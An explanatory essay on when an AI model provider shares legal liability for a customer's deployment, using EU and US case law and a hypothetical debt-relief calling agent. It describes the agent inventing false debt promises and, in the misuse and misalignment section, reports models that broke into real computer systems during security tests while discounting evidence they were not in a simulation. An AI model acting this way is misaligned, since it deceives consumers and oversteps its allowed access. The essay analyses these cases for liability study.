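# How closely an AI model provider can be involved in a customer's deployment before sharing responsibility

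## The parties, the harms and the ways a provider can take part

A model provider is a company that develops an AI model and supplies it to others. Its business customers use the model to serve the public. For example, a bank has it answer questions about accounts, and an insurer has it take claims over the telephone. When such a deployment harms someone, the customer is the obvious party to blame, because it chose to run the system and dealt with the injured person. Whether the provider is also responsible is less clear, and depends largely on what it did for that customer.

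At one extreme, the provider sells everyone the same model on the same terms and has little further contact with customers. Its position somewhat resembles that of a telephone company. Courts and legislatures have often been lenient towards neutral conduits, which are carriers or services that pass on what others send without choosing the content or the recipients. At the other extreme, the provider trains a special version of the model for one customer, writes its instructions, reads its conversations and sends engineers to build the system around it. Involvement means anything the provider does for one customer's deployment beyond the standard supply. The legal question is how much involvement, and what kind, makes the provider responsible alongside the customer.

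### From the model to the person harmed

A third company often stands between the provider and the customer. For example, a developer makes a model that can summarise text, an integrator builds it into a video-meeting program, and a business buys the program to write up its minutes. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from a software trade association, describes the chain this way and calls the business at the end of it the "deployer", as statutes often do. One company can fill several of these roles. The other parties are users, who type or speak to the system, and outsiders, who never chose to deal with it. Outsiders have no contract with anyone in the chain, so any claim they have must come from the general law.

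BSA also separates the model from the system, comparing the model to a car's engine and the rest of the system to the steering wheel, seats and controls. The distinction matters for harm because a model cannot make phone calls on its own. Someone, who may or may not be the provider, has to connect it to a telephone line, give it numbers to call and tell it what the call is for.

BSA argues that each party's duties should depend on what it knows. The developer knows how it trained the model but generally cannot see how others use it. The integrator knows what changes it made. The deployer knows little about the training, but it sees the outputs and hears the complaints, so BSA would have it monitor the system in use. BSA represents companies that sell software, and they benefit from a rule that leaves much of the work to their customers. Still, the argument is reasonable where knowledge is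 divided this way. That premise is weakest for a provider whose own engineer works in the customer's office and reads the logs.

### An invented case

A hypothetical debt-relief company charges people a fee for negotiating with their creditors to reduce what they owe. It uses an AI agent to phone and text consumers who may be in debt, explain the programme and sign them up. The agent runs on a provider's model, and an ordinary telephone carrier carries the calls and messages.

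The agent contacts people on the national do-not-call list, where consumers register to refuse sales calls, because nobody had checked the company's contact list against it. The agent also falsely tells some consumers that the programme will wipe out half their debt within six months and that no creditor can sue them in the meantime. Neither the company nor the provider instructed it to make these claims. Some of these consumers stop paying their creditors, who then sue them.

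The unwanted call is a harm of selection, because it would be wrong even if everything the agent said were true. The false promise is a harm of content, and it would be just as bad if the consumer had asked for the call. A provider might contribute to one of these harms without contributing to the other.

### What a provider can do for a customer

**Access through an interface.** The customer's software sends text or sound over the internet to the machines that run the model, which send back a reply. Those machines usually belong to the provider or to a cloud company it works with. The provider's model therefore produces every reply, possibly without any employee of the provider knowing about the conversation. The customer decides what to send and what to do with the answer. The provider has already decided how to train the model, what it should refuse and which uses to forbid, but it made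 those decisions for all customers at once. If the provider publishes the model for download, the customer can run it on its own machines, and the provider may never learn of the use.

**General documentation.** Providers publish guides, sample code and model instructions for common jobs. Customers choose what to copy into their own systems, and nothing runs until they do. Publishing a guide to building chatbots hardly involves the provider in any particular chatbot, but a ready-made script for cold-calling people in debt would be harder to classify, even on a public page.

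**Fine-tuning** is the further training of a finished model on chosen examples to change its behaviour. The debt-relief company might hand over several thousand transcripts of its past sales calls. Computers, normally the provider's, then adjust the model's internal numbers until its replies resemble the salespeople's, and the company gets a version of the model that only it uses. In self-service fine-tuning, the customer picks the examples and starts the run. In a closer arrangement, the provider's staff select and clean the examples and judge whether the result is good enough. Nobody can tell from the adjusted numbers what the model will say, so it can pick up a habit from the old calls without anyone having written that habit as an instruction.

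**Writing the system prompt.** The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. It may run to many pages, and it is stored in the customer's application or on a platform the provider operates. It is in plain language, so a manager or a judge can read it, unlike the result of fine-tuning. Whoever drafts it decides what the agent should try to achieve and what it must never say, subject to any approval by the customer.

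**Monitoring.** When conversations pass through the provider's machines, the provider can record and search them. Software can flag suspicious conversations for employees to read. A provider may do this for all customers to catch abuse, or for one customer to make its agent work better. The contract normally sets how long records are kept and who may read them. Monitoring doesn't change what the agent says, but it gives the provider knowledge of how the agent is used, and the provider can usually cut the customer off.

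**Embedded engineers.** An embedded engineer, known in the industry as a "forward deployed engineer", is a provider's employee who works inside the customer's organisation to build its AI system. OpenAI's vacancy notice *Forward Deployed Engineer* gives the engineer ownership of "discovery, technical scoping, system design, build, and production rollout". The engineer connects the provider's model to the customer's databases, tools and business processes. Formally, the customer's managers decide what the system is for, but the engineer makes many design choices that those managers may be unable to assess.

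At the Spanish bank BBVA, for example, the risk team had worked alone on a credit-risk tool for months before an OpenAI engineer showed it another way to build one, with some AI agents checking the output of others. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. Usually one to five such engineers join a customer, for months or sometimes years. An engineer who stays that long may well also write the prompt and read the transcripts, so this form of involvement tends to lead to others.

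**A provider can choose whom a campaign contacts and when.** Someone has to select people from the customer's records or a list the customer has bought, and decide when and how often to contact them. They can do this in a spreadsheet or dialling software, on the customer's machines or the provider's, without using the language model. In the announcements of their deployment businesses, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it makes these choices, so for now this is the far end of the range of provider involvement.

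The ways of taking part are ordered from the least contact with the customer's dealings with the public to the most. More contact does not necessarily carry more legal weight. A provider that only reads transcripts contributes less to a call than one that wrote the prompt, but it may know far more about what the agent is telling people.

In the debt-relief case the provider may do any of five things:

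- supply access and nothing else
- fine-tune the model on the company's past sales calls
- write the system prompt
- read the transcripts
- choose the recipients

The facts otherwise stay the same, down to the false promises that nobody asked for.

### The move into deployment

In May 2026 the two best-known American providers both set up companies to build customers' systems. Until recently, a provider could plausibly say that this work was a different business from its own.

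OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company on May 11 with more than $4 billion of initial investment and an agreement to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 embedded engineers and deployment specialists. An engagement begins with a study of where AI would be most useful. The customer's leaders and the engineers then select a few workflows, and the engineers "design, build, test, and deploy production systems" inside the organisation. OpenAI owns a majority of the company and controls it. OpenAI describes the company both as a standalone business unit and as "an extension of OpenAI", so lawyers on either side of a dispute over OpenAI's responsibility could quote the announcement.

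The company has since grown. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, and Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* put the enlarged staff at hundreds of embedded engineers. Some of OpenAI's in-house engineers were to join the company on loan, 赵 reported, while it was still choosing its first customers. According to the newsletter Engineering Leadership, OpenAI intends to keep its own embedded team fairly small and let the Deployment Company expand.

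Anthropic announced its own venture on May 4, a week before OpenAI, with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The venture's customers are mid-sized companies that lack the staff to build such systems themselves. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices, where engineers would sit down with clinicians and build tools for documentation, medical coding and insurers' approvals. The backers committed about $1.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (2026).

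Anthropic (2026) called the firm a "standalone entity" with Anthropic engineering staff embedded in its team. The firm took the name Ode with Anthropic in July. Hellman & Friedman (2026) described its operational core as engineers from Anthropic and the staff of Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May. Dina (2026) explains in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* that Ode uses Anthropic's models where it can and rivals' models otherwise, so on some jobs it integrates a competitor's model. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* that Ode has bought a consultancy, its first purchase since the launch.

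A European counterpart may follow. In October, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg were setting up a consultancy in London and Berlin. *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (The News International, 2026) adds that the consultancy will be an independent company, will embed consultants and engineers with clients, and should open by the end of the year.

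These corporate arrangements make it harder to identify who caused a harm. If an Ode team builds a harmful system, the injured person has to work out whether Ode acted, Anthropic acted, or both acted through the same engineer. Outside firms complicate this further. Greiner (2026) reports in *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* that IBM's consultants will include embedded engineers trained by OpenAI. These engineers would use OpenAI's methods without being its employees.

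The product closest to the debt-relief agent is OpenAI Presence, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in July for voice and chat agents. Its listed uses include customer support and outbound sales. Customers cannot set it up themselves. OpenAI's engineers and selected integrators lead each deployment. According to an OpenAI help page, they and the customer define the goals, connect the systems, encode policies and permissions, run tests and monitor the results after launch.

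The customer keeps a good deal of authority in this arrangement. It sets the policies, including when the agent needs approval and when a person should take over. After launch, records of real conversations show where the agent falls short, OpenAI's coding tool Codex proposes changes, and the customer's teams test and approve them. OpenAI also says that it uses generalised lessons from every deployment in its research. Each contract determines who may look at which records, so it is impossible to tell from the product description alone how much OpenAI's staff know about a given customer's calls.

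Payment by results may tie the parties even more closely together. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some large customers can now pay only when the AI completes a task, such as handling a support request. The headline of The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* indicates that Ode is also pushing for this kind of payment. A provider paid for each completed sign-up would profit from the debt-relief agent's false promises more directly than a seller of computing time would.

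### Liability, regulatory duty and blame

"Responsible" can refer to several kinds of liability, and a party can have one without the others. Direct liability is legal responsibility for one's own wrongful act or defective product, as when a garage fits faulty brakes and the car crashes. Secondary liability is legal responsibility for helping or inducing another's wrongful act, such as lending a van to a friend while knowing that the friend plans a burglary. Vicarious liability is a company's legal responsibility for the acts of someone working on its behalf and under its control, whether or not the company was itself at fault. For example, a courier firm must compensate a pedestrian its driver knocked down, even if it trained the driver carefully.

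The consumers in the debt-relief case could bring direct, secondary or vicarious claims against the provider, and each requires different proof. On a direct claim, they might argue that the model was defective or that the provider in substance made the calls itself. For a secondary claim, they must prove that the debt-relief company committed a wrong and, usually, what the provider knew or intended. For a vicarious claim, they must show that the wrongdoer was working for the provider and under its control. An embedded engineer seems more likely to fit that description than the company, which is the provider's paying customer.

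The provider and the company can both be liable for the same loss, so a finding against the provider does not necessarily clear the company. Their contract may determine which of them ultimately pays, but it ordinarily cannot remove the claim of a consumer who never signed it.

A statute may require a company to test a system, keep records or warn users, and a regulator can fine the company for failing to do so before anybody gets hurt. But the statute may give no right to sue to someone harmed by a breach. Moral responsibility does not always match legal responsibility. An employee of the provider who read fifty transcripts full of false promises and did nothing has behaved badly, whatever a court would decide, while the owner of the courier firm may owe damages without being morally at fault.

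### Misuse, carelessness and misalignment

A provider's responsibility depends as much on how the harm came about as on how closely the provider was involved. In misuse, the customer or its users intend the harm or knowingly risk it. The debt-relief company would be misusing the model if it knew that its list was full of registered numbers and called them anyway. If it forgot to check the list, it would be careless instead. The consumer gets the same call in both cases, but a provider that helped a careless customer is in a different position from one that helped a customer that misused the model.

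Misalignment is a model's pursuit of something that neither the provider nor the customer asked for, and it does happen outside the laboratory. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. These incidents combined human carelessness with the models' own conduct, as many such cases probably will. Many other model faults, such as getting a figure wrong, involve no misalignment, but that does not reduce the harm to a consumer who relied on the figure.

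The leniency towards conduits developed in response to misuse by others. When a swindler lies to a victim by telephone, the telephone company escapes blame because it merely carried the swindler's lie. That reasoning applies only when the wrong starts with someone else. If the debt-relief agent invents the promise that no creditor can sue, the provider's model produced the words, quite possibly on the provider's machines. The claim is then that the provider supplied something faulty, and staying out of the customer's deployment is no defence, just as a car maker does not escape liability for bad brakes because it never dealt with the driver.

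The provider may reply that every general-purpose model makes mistakes, that it warned its customers of this, and that a company that lets such a model sell financial services unsupervised is solely responsible for the result. This argument shifts the blame from a fault in the model back to the customer's carelessness, and in some cases it will be right.

A recording of the call cannot establish which account explains the false promises. The model may have a general tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The company's salespeople may have made the same promises for years, so that fine-tuning on their calls taught the model to repeat them. Or the prompt alone may have caused the promises, by strongly emphasizing sign-ups with little about accuracy. An investigator would have to compare the original model with the fine-tuned one, read the old calls and review each draft of the prompt.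 In the access-only version, the provider has the model and the company has nearly all the other evidence. If the provider embedded an engineer, it may have seen all of this evidence.

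## Neutral supply by carriers, hosts and toolmakers

A provider that sells only access to its model can compare itself to a telephone company, a website that stores users' posts, or a manufacturer that sells tools. The law is fairly lenient towards all three when a customer does wrong, but on different conditions, so a model provider may count as neutral under one body of law and not under another.

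### Common carriage

A common carrier carries goods, passengers or messages for anyone willing to pay, and must by law serve them all on reasonable terms. A telephone company, for example, cannot turn away customers because it dislikes their opinions. It does not choose what they say or whom they call, and in return the law generally does not hold it responsible for their words. This protection covers only the content of messages, so a railway that loses a parcel still has to pay for it.

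The duty to serve is a large part of the justification, since it would be unfair to punish a company for carrying a message it had no right to refuse. Some American states have tried to extend the duty to social media. As Lawfare recounts, they argued that platforms open to everyone could be made to carry speakers they would rather exclude, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2021 that such platforms resemble traditional carriers in many ways. The platforms fought these laws to keep control over what they publish. Model providers would probably object too. A provider with a carrier's duties would have to supply the debt-relief company even if it distrusted the whole industry.

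### The EU's exemptions and the active role

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 exempts certain online services from liability for information that their users provide, without requiring those services to serve everyone. The Act keeps much of the structure of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, as Keller and Barata explain in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, so judgments on the older law still matter. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2022) sets separate conditions for each of three classes of service.

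| Service | Example | Conditions for the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit (Article 4) | An internet access company | It does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter the content |
| Caching (Article 5) | A network that keeps temporary copies of web pages so that they load faster | It leaves the copies unaltered, follows the source's rules on access and updating, and promptly deletes a copy on learning that the original has gone |
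| Hosting (Article 6) | A video platform or a classified-ads site | It does not know of the illegal content, and removes it promptly on finding out |

When someone claims damages, a host also loses the exemption if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. It has no exemption for users acting under its authority or control. A company that loses the exemption is liable only if the injured person shows that it broke some other law. Article 8, which Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* reproduces, rules out any general obligation on these services to monitor what they carry or store.

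Most disputes concern hosts, which have many opportunities to get involved in what their users post. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* traces the distinction between a "neutral role" and an "active role" to two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Google France* (2010), Louis Vuitton complained that Google sold its brand names as advertising keywords, so searches for the brand showed advertisements for imitations. The CJEU held that Google could be a host if its role was technical, automatic and passive, so that it neither knew nor controlled what it stored. Charging money and setting the terms of the service did not make Google's role active, but helping to write the advertisement or pick the keywords might.

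*L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) concerned listings that infringed L'Oréal's trademarks. The CJEU held that eBay would lose the exemption for a listing if it had promoted the listing or helped the seller optimise its presentation, but not if it had only given general advice to all sellers. This distinction closely matches the one between the work a model provider does for one customer and its public guides.

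The CJEU applied the test to automated services in 2021. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that users uploaded, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which ran a file-sharing service. According to the CJEU's summary, both kinds of platform keep the exemption unless an active role gives them knowledge of or control over the content. The operative ruling, in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Joined Cases C-682/18 and C-683/18*, requires knowledge of specific illegal acts. YouTube's software indexed and recommended videos, but this did not give YouTube knowledge of any particular infringement. The CJEU also considered whether a platform itself infringes copyright by making users' uploads available. According to the digest by the case-law publisher IPPT (2021), general awareness of piracy is not enough, but a platform may infringe if a copyright owner warns it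 and it fails to act promptly.

A judgment of December 2, 2025 narrowed the protection. Someone had posted an advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian classifieds site owned by Russmedia Digital, falsely offering a woman's sexual services and showing her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. She won at first but lost on appeal, where the court treated Russmedia as a mere host, according to Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible*.

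The CJEU held that Russmedia was a controller of the woman's data, meaning a party that decides why and how to process personal data. The hosting exemption therefore could not excuse breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Hayes Solicitors' *CJEU Clarifies Controller Status of Online Marketplace Operators in Russmedia* notes that an operator can be a controller even when users upload the advertisements themselves. Such a site could previously wait for a complaint, but it must now look for sensitive personal data before publication and check that the advertiser is the person whose data it is.

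Lawyers disagree about how much the Russmedia ruling changes. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls it a departure from long-standing case law. Taylor Wessing (2025) applies the same reasoning to the Digital Services Act, and adds that a platform with enough control can be a controller of non-sensitive personal data. VISCHER's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025) argues that commentators who announce the end of the host's exemption have misread the court's reasoning. VISCHER seems right about harms that do not involve personal data, such as the sale of a counterfeit handbag.

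In a European version of the debt-relief case, though, every call would involve personal data, including a name, a number and a debt. A provider that handled this data only on the company's instructions would normally be a processor, which has fewer duties than a controller. If it also used the calls for its own research, it might become a controller, and the hosting exemption would not protect it from a GDPR claim.

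### Aiding and abetting in *Twitter v. Taamneh*

American cases on neutral supply often depend on how far a supplier can go before it takes part in its customer's wrong. Internet platforms also have statutory immunity for other people's content under Section 230. The leading recent case on aiding and abetting arose from a 2017 attack carried out on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS, which killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 others at an Istanbul nightclub. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that imposes liability on anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance".

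In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack argued that social media companies had aided and abetted it. The family alleged that the companies let ISIS use their platforms, that their algorithms recommended ISIS content to people likely to be interested in it, and that they knew about the content but removed too little of it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations were not enough to make the companies liable.

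The Court took its framework from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case in which a burglar's partner, who had kept the books for his sales of stolen goods, shared liability for a killing he committed during a burglary. The person aided must have committed a wrong. The helper must have been generally aware of having a role in illegal activity, and must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether help was substantial, courts consider six factors:

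- the nature of the act assisted
- the amount of help
- whether the helper was present
- the helper's relationship to the wrongdoer
- the helper's state of mind
- how long the help lasted

Knowledge and assistance can partly make up for each other, so a helper who knows a great deal may be liable for a smaller contribution than one who knows little.

The family's claim failed because it did not show that the companies had given knowing and substantial assistance. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, their relationship with it was as distant as with most users, and their algorithms matched any content with any interested user. Much of the complaint concerned what the companies had failed to do, but the family could not identify any duty to cut off customers who used the service for illegal ends. Middle Tennessee State University's *Twitter v. Taamneh* quotes Thomas's comparison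 with cell phone companies, which we would not normally describe as aiding drug deals arranged by phone.

One allegation came closer to active participation. The plaintiffs said Google had reviewed and approved some ISIS videos for a programme that shared advertising revenue with their makers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim because the complaint gave no information about the money shared, the number of accounts or the content of the videos. The Court did not say that sharing revenue with a wrongdoer can never create liability, so the issue remains relevant to a model provider paid by results.

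The *Halberstam* factors are also much less favourable to a provider whose engineer has spent a year in the customer's office, because that provider has a close relationship with the customer, gives a lot of help over a long period, and may be present when the wrong occurs. To be liable, the provider must still know about the wrong.

### *Cox v. Sony* and the supplier's intent

Many lower courts used to hold a company liable for others' copyright infringement if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a guest post on a law blog, Ochoa (2026) concludes that the Supreme Court seemingly rejected that standard on March 25, 2026.

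Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other copyright owners hired MarkMonitor to detect illegal sharing of their music and trace it to particular internet connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox says it responded with warnings and temporary suspensions, and that a subscriber faced termination after 13 notices.

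Cox said that this system stopped 98% of the infringement identified. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox employees had also written that they were unwilling to act on notices if it meant losing revenue. A jury found Cox liable and awarded $1 billion. The appeals court threw out the award but upheld the finding of contributory liability, which in copyright law means responsibility for contributing to someone else's infringement. It reasoned that supplying a product while knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe was enough to establish this liability.

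All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Thomas's opinion, for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended the service to be used for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways.

**Inducement** means taking specific steps to encourage infringement. In *Grokster* (2005), two companies had promoted their file-sharing software as a way to download copyrighted works, and the US Supreme Court held that a jury could find them liable.

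**A service tailored to infringement** has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder did not fit this description in a 1984 case. People could use it to copy and sell television programmes, but they could also lawfully record a programme to watch later. Sony was therefore not liable for selling it to the public.

Cox had neither induced infringement nor supplied a service tailored to it. It had discouraged infringement, at least to some extent, and internet access has many lawful uses. The majority held that a provider is not contributorily liable merely because it knows of infringement and does too little about it, however many notices it receives.

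Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's rule. She argued that the Court's earlier cases had left room for other forms of liability, including aiding and abetting. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, an internet company could sell a connection to a man who says his previous supplier cut him off for years of piracy, without being liable. She also thought the rule made a 1998 statute pointless. The statute shielded internet companies from some copyright claims if they had a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and companies that face no liability for ignoring infringers don't need the shield. Thomas replied that the statute created only defences, and that failing to qualify for them did not make anyone liable.

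Sotomayor would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable for the shooting even if they didn't want it to happen. Cox lacked that kind of knowledge because each notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

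She compared the case to *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which Mexico unsuccessfully sued gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The manufacturers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, but they sold through distributors they did not control, and Mexico had not shown that they knew which dealers were responsible. Cox similarly sold connections to smaller internet companies with thousands of customers of their own.

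### The limits of a copyright rule

Lawyers have begun to apply *Cox* to AI. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* mentions generative AI services among the businesses the decision may affect. However, *Cox* is not a general rule for suppliers.

The majority relied on features of copyright law. The Copyright Act does not expressly impose liability for another person's infringement, and the majority was reluctant to extend the liability that earlier courts had added. It also drew support from patent law, which has provisions on inducement and on specially adapted products. The terrorism statute in *Taamneh*, by contrast, expressly covers aiding and abetting. Telemarketing law has its own tests for companies that help a caller.

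Most personal injury and fraud claims arise under state law, which the Supreme Court's reading of a federal copyright statute does not control. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American judge-made law, would hold someone liable for giving substantial assistance to another person's conduct while knowing that it breaches a duty. Under that rule, knowing help can be enough even if the helper neither induced the wrongdoing nor supplied a tool designed for it.

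Cutting off a home's internet connection punishes everyone who lives there, and cutting off a hospital's would be worse, but closing the debt-relief company's account with a model provider would mainly affect the company. A critical commentary, Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026), points out that an electricity company also makes infringement possible. This comparison helps a model provider less, because the provider can usually tell far more than an electricity company about how a business uses its product.

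*Cox* also left other copyright claims unchanged. The appeals court had rejected Sony's claim of vicarious liability, which requires supervision and direct profit, because Cox earned nothing extra from infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. A provider that earns a fee for each sale might not be able to use the same defense. A limit on secondary liability also doesn't help a provider accused of committing the wrong itself.

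### The Rytr case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer-protection agency, has addressed the claim that an AI company supplied a neutral tool. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that gives others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive the public breaks this law itself. This doctrine dates to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing manufacturer that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The shops knew the labels were false but their customers did not, and the manufacturer was liable even though it never dealt with those customers.

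Rytr sold subscriptions to an AI writing assistant with 43 templates, including one for testimonials and reviews. A user chose a tone, typed a few keywords and received a draft to copy. The FTC's September 2024 *Complaint* described a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool produced a testimonial in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less. Twenty-four subscribers had generated more than 10,000 reviews each, and one had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving companies.

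The FTC charged Rytr with providing the means of deception and with an unfair practice, because the review template had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of December 2024 banned it from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating reviews, and was to last at least 20 years. Several industry groups objected that the agency was punishing a company for what others might do with its product. The FTC (2024) answered that the case was "narrowly focused" on its facts and that merely offering to generate reviews was not illegal.

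Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, paper and word processors. The FTC had not identified any published review generated by Rytr. Ferguson accepted that supplying a product with both lawful and unlawful uses can break the law, but only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the particular customer will use it to deceive. His example was a clockmaker that licensed its famous name to a dealer, knew that the dealer was using the name to mislead buyers, and did nothing.

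Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, emphasized that the tool's users chose the tone, decided whether a review would be favourable, and could edit or discard the result. She argued that even an inaccurate draft can be useful. The dog owner might read the line about shedding, realise that the pet was actually shedding more, and say so in the review.

Ferguson later became chairman, and the FTC set the settlement aside in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the decision on December 22. It was the agency's first action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The plan told the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners listed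 three situations in which the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine may apply:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material, which a seller then uses on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The commissioners found that the complaint against Rytr described none of these. Their finding was generous to Rytr on knowledge, since one subscriber had generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a month, which is hard to explain as honest reviewing. But the FTC had never alleged that anyone at Rytr knew what happened to the reviews.

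No court ruled on either version of the theory, and the FTC's position changed with its membership, so it could change again. The "reason to know" basis for liability is more durable, because even the commissioners who cleared Rytr kept it. It is a stricter standard for suppliers than the one in *Cox*.

### Whether a model provider can be a conduit

Model providers refuse some customers and forbid some uses, which a common carrier generally may not do, so they are not common carriers in the traditional sense. This selectiveness matters much less under other legal rules. Cox's contract prohibited infringement, and the US Supreme Court counted the company's warnings and terminations in its favour. The EU exemptions do not require a service to accept every customer, and both US and EU law give some protection to companies that voluntarily police their services.

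A bigger obstacle is that the model composes the words. The EU exemptions cover information that users provide. Recital 18 of the Digital Services Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, excludes information that comes from the service provider itself, including information developed under the provider's editorial responsibility. When the debt-relief agent says that no creditor can sue, the company has supplied the prompt and the consumer may have asked a question, but neither provided that statement.

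A provider could reasonably object that it had no editorial responsibility because none of its employees saw the sentence, but the word "including" suggests that editorial responsibility is only one example. The provider might still qualify as a host for the prompts and files that customers store on its machines, but that would not protect it from liability for the model's replies.

The provider's better reply is that neutrality can mean treating customers alike. It sells the same general model to everyone on the same terms, and gives no special help to the customer who causes harm. It chose how the model behaves, but did so before the debt-relief company signed up. The maker of a power saw also decides how fast the blade turns, and that does not make it a partner in burglaries people commit with the saw. *Taamneh* and the Betamax case support this view, because in both the supplier offered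 the same product or service to the general public.

This reply works well for misuse. If the debt-relief company instructs the model to lie, the provider is not much more of a participant than the maker of a word processor, even if the model can phrase the lie persuasively. The argument is weaker when the model invents the lie, because a video recorder does not add scenes to the programmes it records. Rytr's tool did add details, but the dissenting commissioners could point to a user who read the draft before posting it, whereas nobody at the debt-relief company reads the agent's sentences before the consumer hears them.

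A provider that sells only access to its model is probably not a conduit for the model's output. It can still defend itself as a neutral toolmaker when customers misuse the model, but not when the harm comes from a defect in the model.

### Access alone in the debt-relief case

In the access-only version, a claim that the provider aided the unwanted calls is weak, whether the company ignored the do-not-call list or forgot to check it. The provider gave the company no special help and never saw its contact list. The model has many lawful uses, so the provider would also pass the *Cox* test if a court applied it to telephone calls. The result might change if the provider had advertised the model as a way to get around the do-not-call rules, which would resemble the promotion in *Grokster*.

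Suppose hundreds of consumers complain to the provider, naming the company and attaching recordings, and the provider does nothing. It still would not be liable under the majority's rule in *Cox*. Sotomayor's approach could lead to a different result. In her view, Cox avoided liability because it did not know who was infringing, whereas the provider knows which business holds the account. If an integrator holds the account instead, the provider may know only that one of the integrator's many customers is making the calls, which is closer to the gun manufacturers' position. The FTC could argue that the complaints gave the provider reason to know that the company was deceiving people.

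The false promises are harder to classify. A statement can be deceptive under Section 5 even if nobody intends to deceive, so the company may have broken the law even though it never asked for the promises. But until a complaint arrives, nobody at the provider knows about the promises or wants them, so a claim that the provider aided the company would probably fail.

The FTC might instead argue that the provider supplied deceptive marketing material, as the manufacturer did with the false wool labels. The comparison is imperfect because the manufacturer shipped labels it knew were false, while the model produced its false promise only after the company had given it a prompt and a sales task. The current FTC would probably reject the argument, because it treated Rytr's output as the users' responsibility even when it contained details that no user had typed. A court might take the argument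 more seriously for a voice agent, because the customer cannot correct a sentence before the consumer hears it.

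## Taking part in a calling or messaging campaign

Under American telemarketing law, a company that is deeply enough involved in an unlawful call counts as a caller, so nobody has to prove that it aided someone else. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) applies to whoever "makes" or "initiates" a call. Because several companies usually work on a calling campaign, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes rules under the Act, has had to decide which of them made or initiated the calls. Its rulings go back more than thirty years and are the most developed American test of how far a supplier can take part in a customer's campaign before it counts as a caller.

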